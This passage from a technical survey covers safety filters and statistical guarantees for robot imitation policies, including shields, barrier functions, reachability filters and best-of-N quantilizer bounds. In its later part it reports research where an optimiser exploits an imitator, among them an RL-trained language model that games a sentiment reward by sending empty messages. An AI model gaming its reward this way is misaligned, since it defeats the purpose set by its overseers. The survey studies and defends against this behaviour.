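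Training on varied data did not remove the need for the shield. Without the shield, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of trials after training on varied paths and in 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%, while the shielded robot had no collisions.

InteR-VLA requires retraining, but this takes fairly little effort for an operator who can fine-tune the policy. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the shielded π0.5 still reached 50% to 60% on the sponge task. Demonstrators can record varied paths without building dangerous scenes or knowing which obstacles the robot will meet.

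## Keeping future states familiar as well as the next action

A robot can drift into unfamiliar states even when no shield changes its actions. Each action may be familiar when the robot executes it, but small errors can gradually move the arm away from the demonstrated paths.

### How small errors add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this assumption is false for an imitation policy, because its own actions affect which states it reaches next.

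Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1% of the states that demonstrators visited, and a task takes 100 steps. If each mistake affected only one step, an average run would contain one wrong step. But suppose the first mistake takes the arm somewhere no demonstrator went, and the policy gets every later step wrong too. About 63% of runs then contain a first mistake, and the expected number of wrong steps is

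$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \big(1 - 0.99^t\big) \approx 37.$$

Ross and Bagnell show that the error can grow with the square of the task's length. Their bound for an error rate $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps is of order $T^2\varepsilon$, which equals 100, or every step, for a 100-step task with a 1% error rate. The quadratic growth is easier to see when mistakes are rarer. If the error rate is 0.1% and every step after the first mistake is also wrong, a policy takes an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If the policy always returned to the demonstrated path after a mistake, doubling the task's length would only double its errors.

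The bound counts a step as wrong whenever the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. That works for chess moves or words, but a robot's actions are continuous and almost never match exactly, so nearly every step counts as wrong and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measure how far apart the two actions are. They prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps $H$, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In their worst case, the error during a run is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the training error, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

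The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same commands. Each has a demonstrator whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system the policy will control. Both systems would be stable if the policy sent no commands, but then it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. A policy that imitates them amplifies small errors in at least one of the systems.

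This result covers every method that learns only from recorded data, including offline reinforcement learning, but only for policies whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness is the same in every state. It need not apply to diffusion policies or policies that execute chunks of actions. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain imitation, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Sending no commands still did better than any of the learned policies.

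If the system itself may be unstable, compounding error grows exponentially in the worst case for every type of policy. Varied demonstrations are one way to prevent this. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain imitation has limited compounding error if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the intended path and the demonstrator's corrections keep the system stable.

### Looking ahead to the least familiar moment

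Executing the most familiar candidate doesn't prevent drift, because the score covers only the next movement. Suppose 100 recorded runs start with a mug on the counter. In 60, the person pushes the mug towards the tray, and it slides to a different place each time. In the other 40, the person grips the mug, so it stays in the gripper.

| First movement | Similar records of this movement | Similar records at the least familiar later moment, if the robot continues as well as possible | Lower of the two |
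|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Grip | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The push scores higher than gripping the mug when only the next movement is scored. But the push leads to a state that occurs only about twice in the data, whatever the robot does afterwards, so a robot that looks ahead would grip the mug.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, turned this idea into a general method. Let $p(s,a)$ be the density of a state and action in the training data, and $s'$ the state that follows. The look-ahead score $D$ is then

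$$D(s,a) = \min\Big\{p(s,a),\; \max_{a'} D(s',a')\Big\}.$$

An action's score is the lower of its own density and the best score available in the next state. Kang and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the density, which swaps the minimum and maximum but ranks actions the same way. The method's name refers to Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system will stay near a resting point.

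If $D(s,a)$ is at least $c$, the current density is at least $c$, and some action in the next state also has a score of at least $c$. The same argument applies at every later step, so the robot can keep the density at or above $c$ indefinitely.

Checking the density a fixed number of steps ahead does not give this guarantee. For every planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset in which the robot obeys the density limit throughout its plan and then reaches a state where every action is unfamiliar. This happens even if the robot predicts its movements perfectly. Such methods often plan only 10 or 20 steps ahead, while tasks can be 150 times longer.

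The guarantee assumes a correct density model, a correct look-ahead score and a system without randomness. In practice, a network learns the score from recorded transitions, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later steps less weight. Discounting alone weakens the guarantee, because the density that the robot can maintain after $t$ steps falls to $c^{\gamma^{-t}}$. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 0.002 after 100 steps. Errors in the density model and the learned score weaken the guarantee further.

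An operator also has to choose the limit $c$. Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop to a target. With a loose limit the robot fell over, and with a moderate one it reached the target. With a strict limit it stood still, which kept it in familiar states but didn't complete the task.

### A barrier learned from safe runs

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to camera images, using only recordings of safe behaviour. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers (the latent state), and another predicts how an action changes that state. A third network learns a barrier function that is positive in recorded states and negative elsewhere. At run time, a filter finds the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies the barrier condition, as a shield does when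 the dynamics are known. The whole computation takes less than 5 milliseconds.

Training the barrier also requires examples of unfamiliar states, which the recordings don't contain. Castañeda and colleagues generate them by sampling random actions in recorded states and keeping those to which an imitation model assigns low probability. They predict the next state after each of these actions and label it unfamiliar. The recordings must not include any state from which failure is unavoidable, because the barrier would treat that state as acceptable.

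They compared the barrier with two filters that check only the next step, one based on the density of the action and the other on disagreement within an ensemble. In one simulation, a simple controller steered a round robot straight towards its goal, even when an obstacle was in the way. In the other, it drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with corners. The collision figures are shares of time, and the intervention figures are sums of the squared changes to the controller's commands. For the two simpler filters, the table uses the threshold that gave the fewest collisions.

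| Filter | Collisions, robot | Intervention, robot | Collisions, car | Intervention, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Density of the next action | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |

The barrier had fewer collisions than the density filter and changed the commands much less. Part of its advantage may come from different fallbacks, because the two simpler filters executed the original command if none of 200 sampled actions passed their check.

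Castañeda and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the robot stays in familiar states. Training encourages the barrier condition only at the recorded points, and nothing ensures that it holds between them.

### Predicting failures before they are visible

A filter trained only on safe runs cannot distinguish a harmless new state from a dangerous one. Recordings of failures can supply the missing information. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such recordings to build a latent safety filter that works inside a learned world model. The world model converts images into a latent state $z$ and predicts the next latent state $z'$ for each action. A classifier gives each state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure is already visible.

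The filter then needs to identify the states from which failure is unavoidable. A state's safety value is the lower of its present margin and the best safety value the robot can reach with its next action:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

This is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and it has the same form as the look-ahead score for familiarity. Suppose a mug of coffee is tipping over but hasn't spilled yet, so its margin is 0.5. Whatever the arm does, the next state is a spill with a value of −1, so the tipping mug also has a value of −1. An upright mug with a margin of 1 has a value of 1, because the arm can leave it alone.

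To learn $V$, Nakamura and colleagues train a network by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills. The training also produces a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value. At run time, the robot executes the original policy's action if the predicted next state's value is above a small threshold, and the fallback action otherwise.

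In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule that kept it a set distance away would not have worked. In one recording, the safety value became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%, and all other runs were safe successes. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference.

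The filter also helped when a physical arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening from the inside so nothing could fall out. When the bag was open, this familiar movement often spilled most of the sweets. The filter reduced spills by 63.6%, which matches a fall from 11 to 4 of 15 runs. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. In all but one of the remaining spills, less than 5% of the sweets fell out.

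The filter could prevent these spills because its training data included 150 runs in which the bag spilled. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly solved value function would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the resulting filter labelled states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to escape. This gap made the filter too cautious, but gaps in the data can also make a filter overconfident.

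### UNISafe: treating uncertain predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues show how such overconfidence arises. They trained a world model for a simulated car on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would allow the drive.

Their filter, UNISafe, therefore adds a second number to the latent state. This number, $u$, is the disagreement within an ensemble of small networks that predict the next latent state, measured by the Jensen-Rényi divergence. The safety margin becomes

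$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative, however safe the predicted state looks. The filter then computes the safety value from this margin with the same recursion as before. It can therefore reject an action whose own result is predictable if every continuation leads either to a known failure or to a transition that the ensemble cannot predict.

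The disagreement has to depend on the action as well as the state. A world model can predict an ordinary-looking next state after an unfamiliar movement, as it did for the jumping car, so a score for that state alone would be low. In a test where the data contained no failures, a filter based on the density of latent states detected only 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%, and a filter based on ensemble disagreement detected 95%.

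Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on familiar runs. For block plucking, the task described below, they represent each run by the 95th percentile of its disagreement values, because using the maximum would have set the threshold so high that many unfamiliar transitions passed. With 100 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 96th smallest of these percentiles. In at least 95% of similar runs, at least 95% of transitions then stay at or below it. A normal 60-step run may still contain three transitions above the threshold, but each leads to an override rather than ending the run.

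At each step, the full system makes one of three decisions:

1. If the policy's action leads to a state with a high enough safety value, the robot executes it.
2. Otherwise, the robot executes the fallback action, provided that the ensemble's disagreement about its result is below the threshold.
3. If the fallback is too uncertain as well, the robot halts and a person has to intervene.

### Block plucking and Jenga

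In the main simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, except in the version trained only on successes. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
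| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only, blind to uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the spread of the ensemble's mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with the largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with a density model | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

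UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy. Compared with the filter that ignores uncertainty, it reduced failures by 10 percentage points but raised safe successes by only 4 points. Most of the reduction in failures came from more runs ending with neither a failure nor a completed task. UNISafe also overrode five times as many actions as that filter.

Filtering by the spread of the mean predictions led to slightly fewer failures than filtering by ensemble disagreement, but the arm completed fewer tasks safely than it did with no filter. Ensemble disagreement, which also accounts for the noise in each prediction, gave the best balance between avoiding failures and completing tasks.

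The policy in that test was trained by reinforcement learning. Seo and colleagues also tried a diffusion policy that imitated 200 safe runs, which is closer to a VLA. It failed in 44% of runs without a filter, 51% with the filter that doesn't account for uncertainty, and 15% with UNISafe. But 28% of the runs with UNISafe were unfinished, so safe successes rose only from 52% to 57%. In a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction, failures fell from 58% to 31% and safe successes rose from 17% to 38%.

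Accounting for uncertainty helped less when the data included more unsafe behaviour. In the car simulation, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 safe expert runs with different numbers of random runs, some of which entered the forbidden area. They measured each filter's balanced accuracy in classifying states as safe or unsafe. With no random runs, UNISafe reached 84%, while the filter that does not account for uncertainty reached 50%, the level of chance. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%.

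The filter's accuracy also depended on the calibration of its threshold. In the test without recorded failures, the conformal threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 94%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy to 71%, mainly because the filter then missed most of the unsafe states, while lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy to 90%.

A physical arm then played Jenga, pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs without contact. To compare the filters, they took the recorded commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed and replayed them through each one. The tower collapsed in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that does not account for uncertainty. UNISafe overrode 19% of the commands, and the other filter overrode 8%.

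This is strong evidence that UNISafe can block harmful commands in a familiar set-up. It is little help in judging whether the robot could still play the game, because replayed commands do not adapt after an override and every recording was of a failure. The arrangement of the tower also stayed the same apart from small shifts. In separate demonstrations, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

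Seo and colleagues call their assurance "component-level". It bounds how often the detector labels familiar runs as unfamiliar, but it doesn't cover the safety value, the fallback policy or the robot's physical behaviour. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction occurs. Even then, the world model can mispredict a familiar transition. The ensemble is separate from the world model, so its members' predictions may agree even when the world model is wrong.

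### Safety rules in language

The latent filters above learn a fixed definition of failure, so a new rule requires more training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter that receives the rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5 converts the camera images, the rule and the robot's joint readings into a list of numbers. A network uses these numbers to estimate the safety value of each proposed action under that rule. If the value is too low, the filter samples alternatives and, among those that pass, executes the one closest to the original action.

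In simulation, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% to 46% of episodes when the robot moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped a table. But with the filter, the robot placed the block in 40% of episodes instead of 100%, and wiped away 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. Relying on camera images explains only part of the remaining collisions, because a version that received exact object positions still had collisions in 46% of block-moving episodes and 48% of wiping episodes.

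The filter did better at making the robot pick up coloured blocks in the correct order. The unfiltered controller always reached for a wrong block. With the filter, the robot kept to the correct order in 80% of episodes with three blocks and 64% with four, although it never finished the four-block stack.

To test whether the filter follows the rule or avoids everything, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one as forbidden. They steered the robot towards each object in turn, first with objects from the training data and then with new ones.

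| Task | Hit the forbidden object, familiar | Touched the permitted object, familiar | Hit the forbidden object, new | Touched the permitted object, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 26% | 74% | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping a table | 38% | 56% | 56% | 70% |

A filter that ignored the rule would have similar rates for both objects. When the robot moved a block, the gap between these rates shrank from 48 percentage points with familiar objects to 8 with new ones, so little of the rule's effect remained. When it wiped a table, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 14, but the robot hit the forbidden object more often than it had with familiar objects.

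Rules about new colours carried over better. With three blocks, the robot kept to the correct order in 82% of episodes, about the same as with familiar colours. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% with familiar colours to 44% with new ones. When both the colours and the shapes were new, the rate was 72% with three blocks.

These rules were all of the same types as those in training, which were about avoiding objects or grasping a particular block. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey a rule and does not yet extend to other types of rule, so an operator could not simply add "keep the mug upright".

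To learn such a rule, the filter would need many labelled violations. The simulator supplied labels for distances, but a spill or an unstable stack is harder to define. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether vision-language models could supply the labels, using 250 images of failures and 250 of acceptable states. The most accurate of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the acceptable states but only 56.4% of the failures. A filter trained on those labels would treat many failures as safe. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.

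## What staying close to the training behaviour guarantees, and under which assumptions

The verifiers and filters described so far rely on learned scores, which can be wrong. But if the robot only executes samples from its base policy, best-of-N can make a harmful action more likely by only a limited factor, however wrong the scores are. How useful this guarantee is depends on how often the base policy would cause harm by itself.

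### The worst that a bad score can do

Suppose that in a given state a single sample from the base policy is harmful with probability $p$. The robot draws $N$ independent candidates and executes one of them unchanged. It can execute a harmful candidate only if at least one of the $N$ is harmful. All of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

The first inequality is an equality only for the worst possible score, which ranks a harmful candidate highest whenever there is one. A score unrelated to harm leaves the probability at $p$, and a good score lowers it. The simpler bound $Np$ is the sum of the candidates' separate chances of being harmful, so it holds even if the samples are correlated.

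If $p$ is at most one in a million in every state the robot reaches, the chance of harm with 16 candidates is at most 0.0016% per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, or about eight minutes at half a second each, it is at most 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for the policy alone. Over an eight-hour shift, the limits are 60% and 5.6%, respectively.

Current policies are far from that level. In Bolla's simulations, π0.5 without a filter broke a safety rule in 29.5% of its LIBERO-10 episodes. If that risk were spread evenly over the decisions in an episode, the bound for 16 candidates would be $1 - 0.705^{16}$, or 99.6%, which is too high to be useful.

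The bound also requires each candidate to come from the base policy at the settings used to estimate $p$. Raising the sampling temperature changes $p$. The bound doesn't cover RoboMonkey's extra candidates, because they come from a separate fitted distribution.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a decision rule with the same kind of limit. It ranks actions by a score and picks at random from the top share $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions people would take. Its main property is that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution (Carey, 2019, *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*). Average harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, even when some harms are much worse than others. For example, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base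 distribution (*New paper*, 2015, a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked).

Best-of-N has the same property, which follows from an exact formula in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let $\pi(a)$ be the base policy's probability of action $a$. Let $F$ be the probability that a sample scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, then $F - F^- = \pi(a)$. Best-of-N executes $a$ when all $N$ samples score no higher than $a$ but not all of them score lower:

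$$\pi_N(a) = F^N - (F^-)^N \le N(F - F^-) = N\pi(a).$$

The inequality holds because the slope of $x^N$ never exceeds $N$ between 0 and 1.

Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with $q = 1/16$ thus have the same limit. On average, the quantilizer's choice outranks 96.9% of base samples, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, so the quantilizer gains slightly more for the same worst case. Best-of-16 is easier to run because it doesn't require working out where the top sixteenth begins.

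Taylor also proved that no rule gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer when the designer knows only that the base distribution has low average hidden harm, meaning harm that the score leaves out. Carey shows that this result depends on a limit to how much benefit the score leaves out. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in low-ranked actions could offset large hidden harms in the top-ranked ones, and the average would still look acceptable.

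Adding a familiarity term to a score gives no such protection by itself, because the loss can be unlimited if the rule can choose an action that demonstrators never took. The novelty penalty $\hat Q - \lambda u$ from an earlier section has this problem when its candidates come from an outside planner, but when they come from the base policy, the factor of $N$ still limits the loss.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores rewarded the wrong thing, such as leaning forward instead of hopping forward. The quantilizers did better than pure optimisation on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations.

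*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. It also warns that lowering the share $q$ is tempting because it seems to improve performance, but the risk rises until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The same warning applies to increasing the number of candidates.

### Divergence is a weaker limit than the likelihood ratio

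Researchers more often describe the effect of best-of-N by its KL divergence from the base policy, the average logarithm of the factor by which selection has changed an action's probability. Let $u$ be the share of base samples that score lower than the executed action. For continuous actions, selection multiplies the probability density at $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $N$ samples is $-1/N$, so

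$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\Vert\, \pi) = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 16$ this is 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit when some actions have substantial probability. If a policy has just two equally likely actions, best-of-N almost always picks the better one when $N$ is large, and the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. They credit *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) with extending the upper limit to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

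For rare harms, a limit on divergence is much weaker than a limit on the likelihood ratio. Suppose harm has a probability of one in a million under the base policy. Another policy could cause harm 16.5% of the time and still have a divergence of only

$$0.165 \log\frac{0.165}{10^{-6}} + 0.835 \log\frac{0.835}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 1.83.$$

Best-of-16 stays within the same divergence, but it can't raise the probability of harm above 0.0016%. An operator who wants to rule out rare accidents should therefore ask for the largest factor by which any action can become more likely, rather than the average divergence.

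### Likelihood ratios multiply over an episode

The factor of 16 applies to one decision. Over two decisions, a particular pair of actions can become up to 256 times as likely, and over four, a particular sequence can become up to 65,536 times as likely.

A mug stands four nudges from the edge of a counter. At each decision, the base policy has a 1% chance of nudging it outwards, so the probability of four nudges in a row is one in 100 million. If the robot instead samples 16 actions independently and selects one using a bad score that always ranks the nudge highest, the chance of a nudge at each decision rises to $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 14.9%. The probability of four in a row is then about 0.05%, nearly 49,000 times as high.

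The per-decision bound is still correct at every step. None of the first three nudges breaks anything, so $p$ is zero until the mug stands at the edge, where $p$ is 1%. The base policy almost never gets the mug there, so an estimate of $p$ from its runs would be tiny. Selection changes which states the robot visits, just as compounding imitation errors do, and that estimate may not apply in the new states.

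According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games for a similar reason. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to problems with many steps and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. The method covers problems with a finite set of states, which a robot that works from camera images does not have in any usable form.

Selecting at only a few decisions is a simple way to limit the growth. If the robot picks from four candidates at three decisions and takes a single sample everywhere else, no complete run can become more than $4^3 = 64$ times as likely as under the base policy. If the base policy causes harm in one run in 100,000, the robot would then cause harm in at most 64 in 100,000. This bound doesn't require knowing $p$ in each state. Park and colleagues found that candidates differ in useful ways only at certain moments, such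 as during a grasp, so a robot could keep much of the benefit by selecting only at those moments.

The argument works because the world's responses cancel out. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's choices and the world's responses, and selection changes only the choices. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the same fact to set the limit from data. They start with recorded runs of a safe policy $\pi_0$ and estimate the loss $\ell$ of a new policy $\pi$ by reweighting each record:

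$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\,\ell(s,a)\right].$$

Prinster and colleagues' method starts with a cautious value for the permitted ratio and raises it step by step, stopping before the estimated risk plus a safety margin exceeds the user's tolerance. They tested it on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. Using the method on a robot would require computing each action's probability under both policies, which is hard for flow-based VLAs. They also note that the method assumes a stationary environment.

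### The base policy is not the demonstrator

All these limits compare the robot with its base policy. The people who run it usually trust the demonstrators instead. Let $p_D$ be the probability that a demonstrator would cause harm in this state, and $\delta$ the largest difference between the probabilities that demonstrator and policy give to any set of actions there. Then $p \le p_D + \delta$, and

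$$P(\text{harm}) \le N(p_D + \delta).$$

If $p_D$ is one in a million and the imitation error $\delta$ is 1%, the bound for 16 candidates is 16%, nearly all of it from $\delta$. With the glass on the counter, careful people would almost never take the low path, but the policy takes it 90% of the time, so $\delta$ is about 0.9 and the bound is useless even for two candidates. Training can make $\delta$ small on average over the states in the data, but it doesn't measure $\delta$ in states outside the data.

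Cohen, Bengio and colleagues analyse this gap for language models in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Developers first train such a model to imitate text, then improve it by reinforcement learning while penalising it for diverging from the original imitator. They hope that staying close to the imitator also keeps the model close to the people being imitated.

An improved policy can stay close to an imitator that closely matches a trusted person and still diverge widely from that person. Suppose the person never takes a certain bad action, while the imitator and the improved policy each take it with probability 0.5% and otherwise match the person. The improved policy has zero divergence from the imitator, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only $-\log 0.995 \approx 0.005$. But the improved policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes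 does what the person never does. Imitation training reduces the person's divergence from the imitator, which penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out actions the person takes but only lightly for allowing actions the person doesn't take.

### How an optimiser can exploit an open-minded imitator

The full argument of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out many actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it gives them some probability.
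2. An optimiser that stays close to the imitator can pick out those actions and make them far more likely.
3. Behaviour that gets nearly the highest possible score is simple, in the sense that a short program can describe it: "search for whatever maximises the score".
4. An open-minded imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that considers every demonstrator a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. For any model of the mug demonstrator, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until a glass first appears on the counter, and score-maximising behaviour from then on. Both models fit the data equally well because no recorded run contains a glass. But the second model's program is longer, and each extra bit halves its weight, so 20 extra bits would leave it with about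 a millionth of the first model's weight.

An optimiser can therefore switch to maximising the score once the glass appears, at a total divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. This total doesn't grow with the length of the episode, because after a few such actions the imitator's own predictions shift to the second model, and continuing adds almost no divergence. The theorem holds regardless of how safe the demonstrators were.

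More demonstrations help very little. The bound depends on the amount of data only through the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen. That complexity rises as data accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

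They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and its total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, for half the maximum reward.

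Most of the teacher's divergence came in the first few turns, and further silence added little. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. GPT-3.5, as the judge, rated the unoptimised model better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teachers and 89% with the 20-nat ones.

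The experiment supports the first, second and fourth steps. It doesn't test the third, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Mixtral also differs from the theorem's idealised imitator, although its training has a similar objective.

### What carries over to a robot with a few candidates

The gap between policy and demonstrator applies fully to robots, since a robot can stay close to its policy and still act very differently from any person. The advice of Cohen and colleagues to count divergence over a whole episode rather than per step also applies. Six best-of-16 decisions, which cover about three seconds of movement, can add up to 11 nats of divergence, more than the smaller budget in their experiment.

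The risk of a sudden switch to unusual behaviour is much smaller when actions are selected at run time. With a budget of 14 nats, a trained optimiser can make a one-in-a-million behaviour nearly certain at once, whereas best-of-16 can raise its probability to at most 0.0016% at the first decision. Many VLAs also receive only the current images and joint angles, so they have no record of their own recent behaviour. One odd action then makes another more likely only if it leaves the arm or the objects in an odd state.

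One objection to the argument is that no real system is an ideal reasoner that considers every program. Cohen and colleagues concede that their imitator is unrealistic, but answer that a problem for perfectly careful reasoning should worry anyone who builds increasingly careful systems. The objection applies more strongly to present robots, but it offers little reassurance, because a policy trained only on an empty counter does not consider alternative hypotheses about the glass at all and can break it even without an optimiser.

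Another reply is to leave out the optimiser. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. For a robot, leaving out the optimiser means taking a single sample, which removes the factor of $N$ but not the imitation error. The theorem becomes more relevant, however, if engineers improve a VLA by reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty before deployment, because best-of-N then multiplies the improved policy's $p$.

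### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues take their remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator in that paper keeps every model of the demonstrator that still has enough weight given the data. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

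Suppose three models remain plausible when the glass appears:

| Model of the demonstrator | Low path | High arc | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The robot takes the high arc 10% of the time, asks 90% of the time, and never takes the low path. If the person's answers rule out model A, the minimums become 0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the robot asks only 30% of the time.

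If the true demonstrator is one of the models, no action is more likely under the pessimistic imitator than under the demonstrator. The imitation error $\delta$ then drops out of the bound, and best-of-N is harmful with probability at most $Np_D$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set throughout with high probability if the threshold for keeping models is low enough, and that requests for help become rarer over time. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with about half a million possible models, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. About three-eighths of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help in roughly 4% of the steps where a recommendation was needed.

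Nobody knows how to run this method at the scale of a VLA. An ensemble of policies is the obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. If all its members resembled model A, their minimum for the low path would be about 0.9, and the robot would rarely ask.

A later method, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), lets an agent optimise most of the time and still hand over control in new situations. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a very large loss, $-L$. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It hands over to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With a large enough $L$, the optimising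 part of the agent never causes an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it before.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run their agent exactly, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that its safety depends on the mentors.

### A checklist of assumptions

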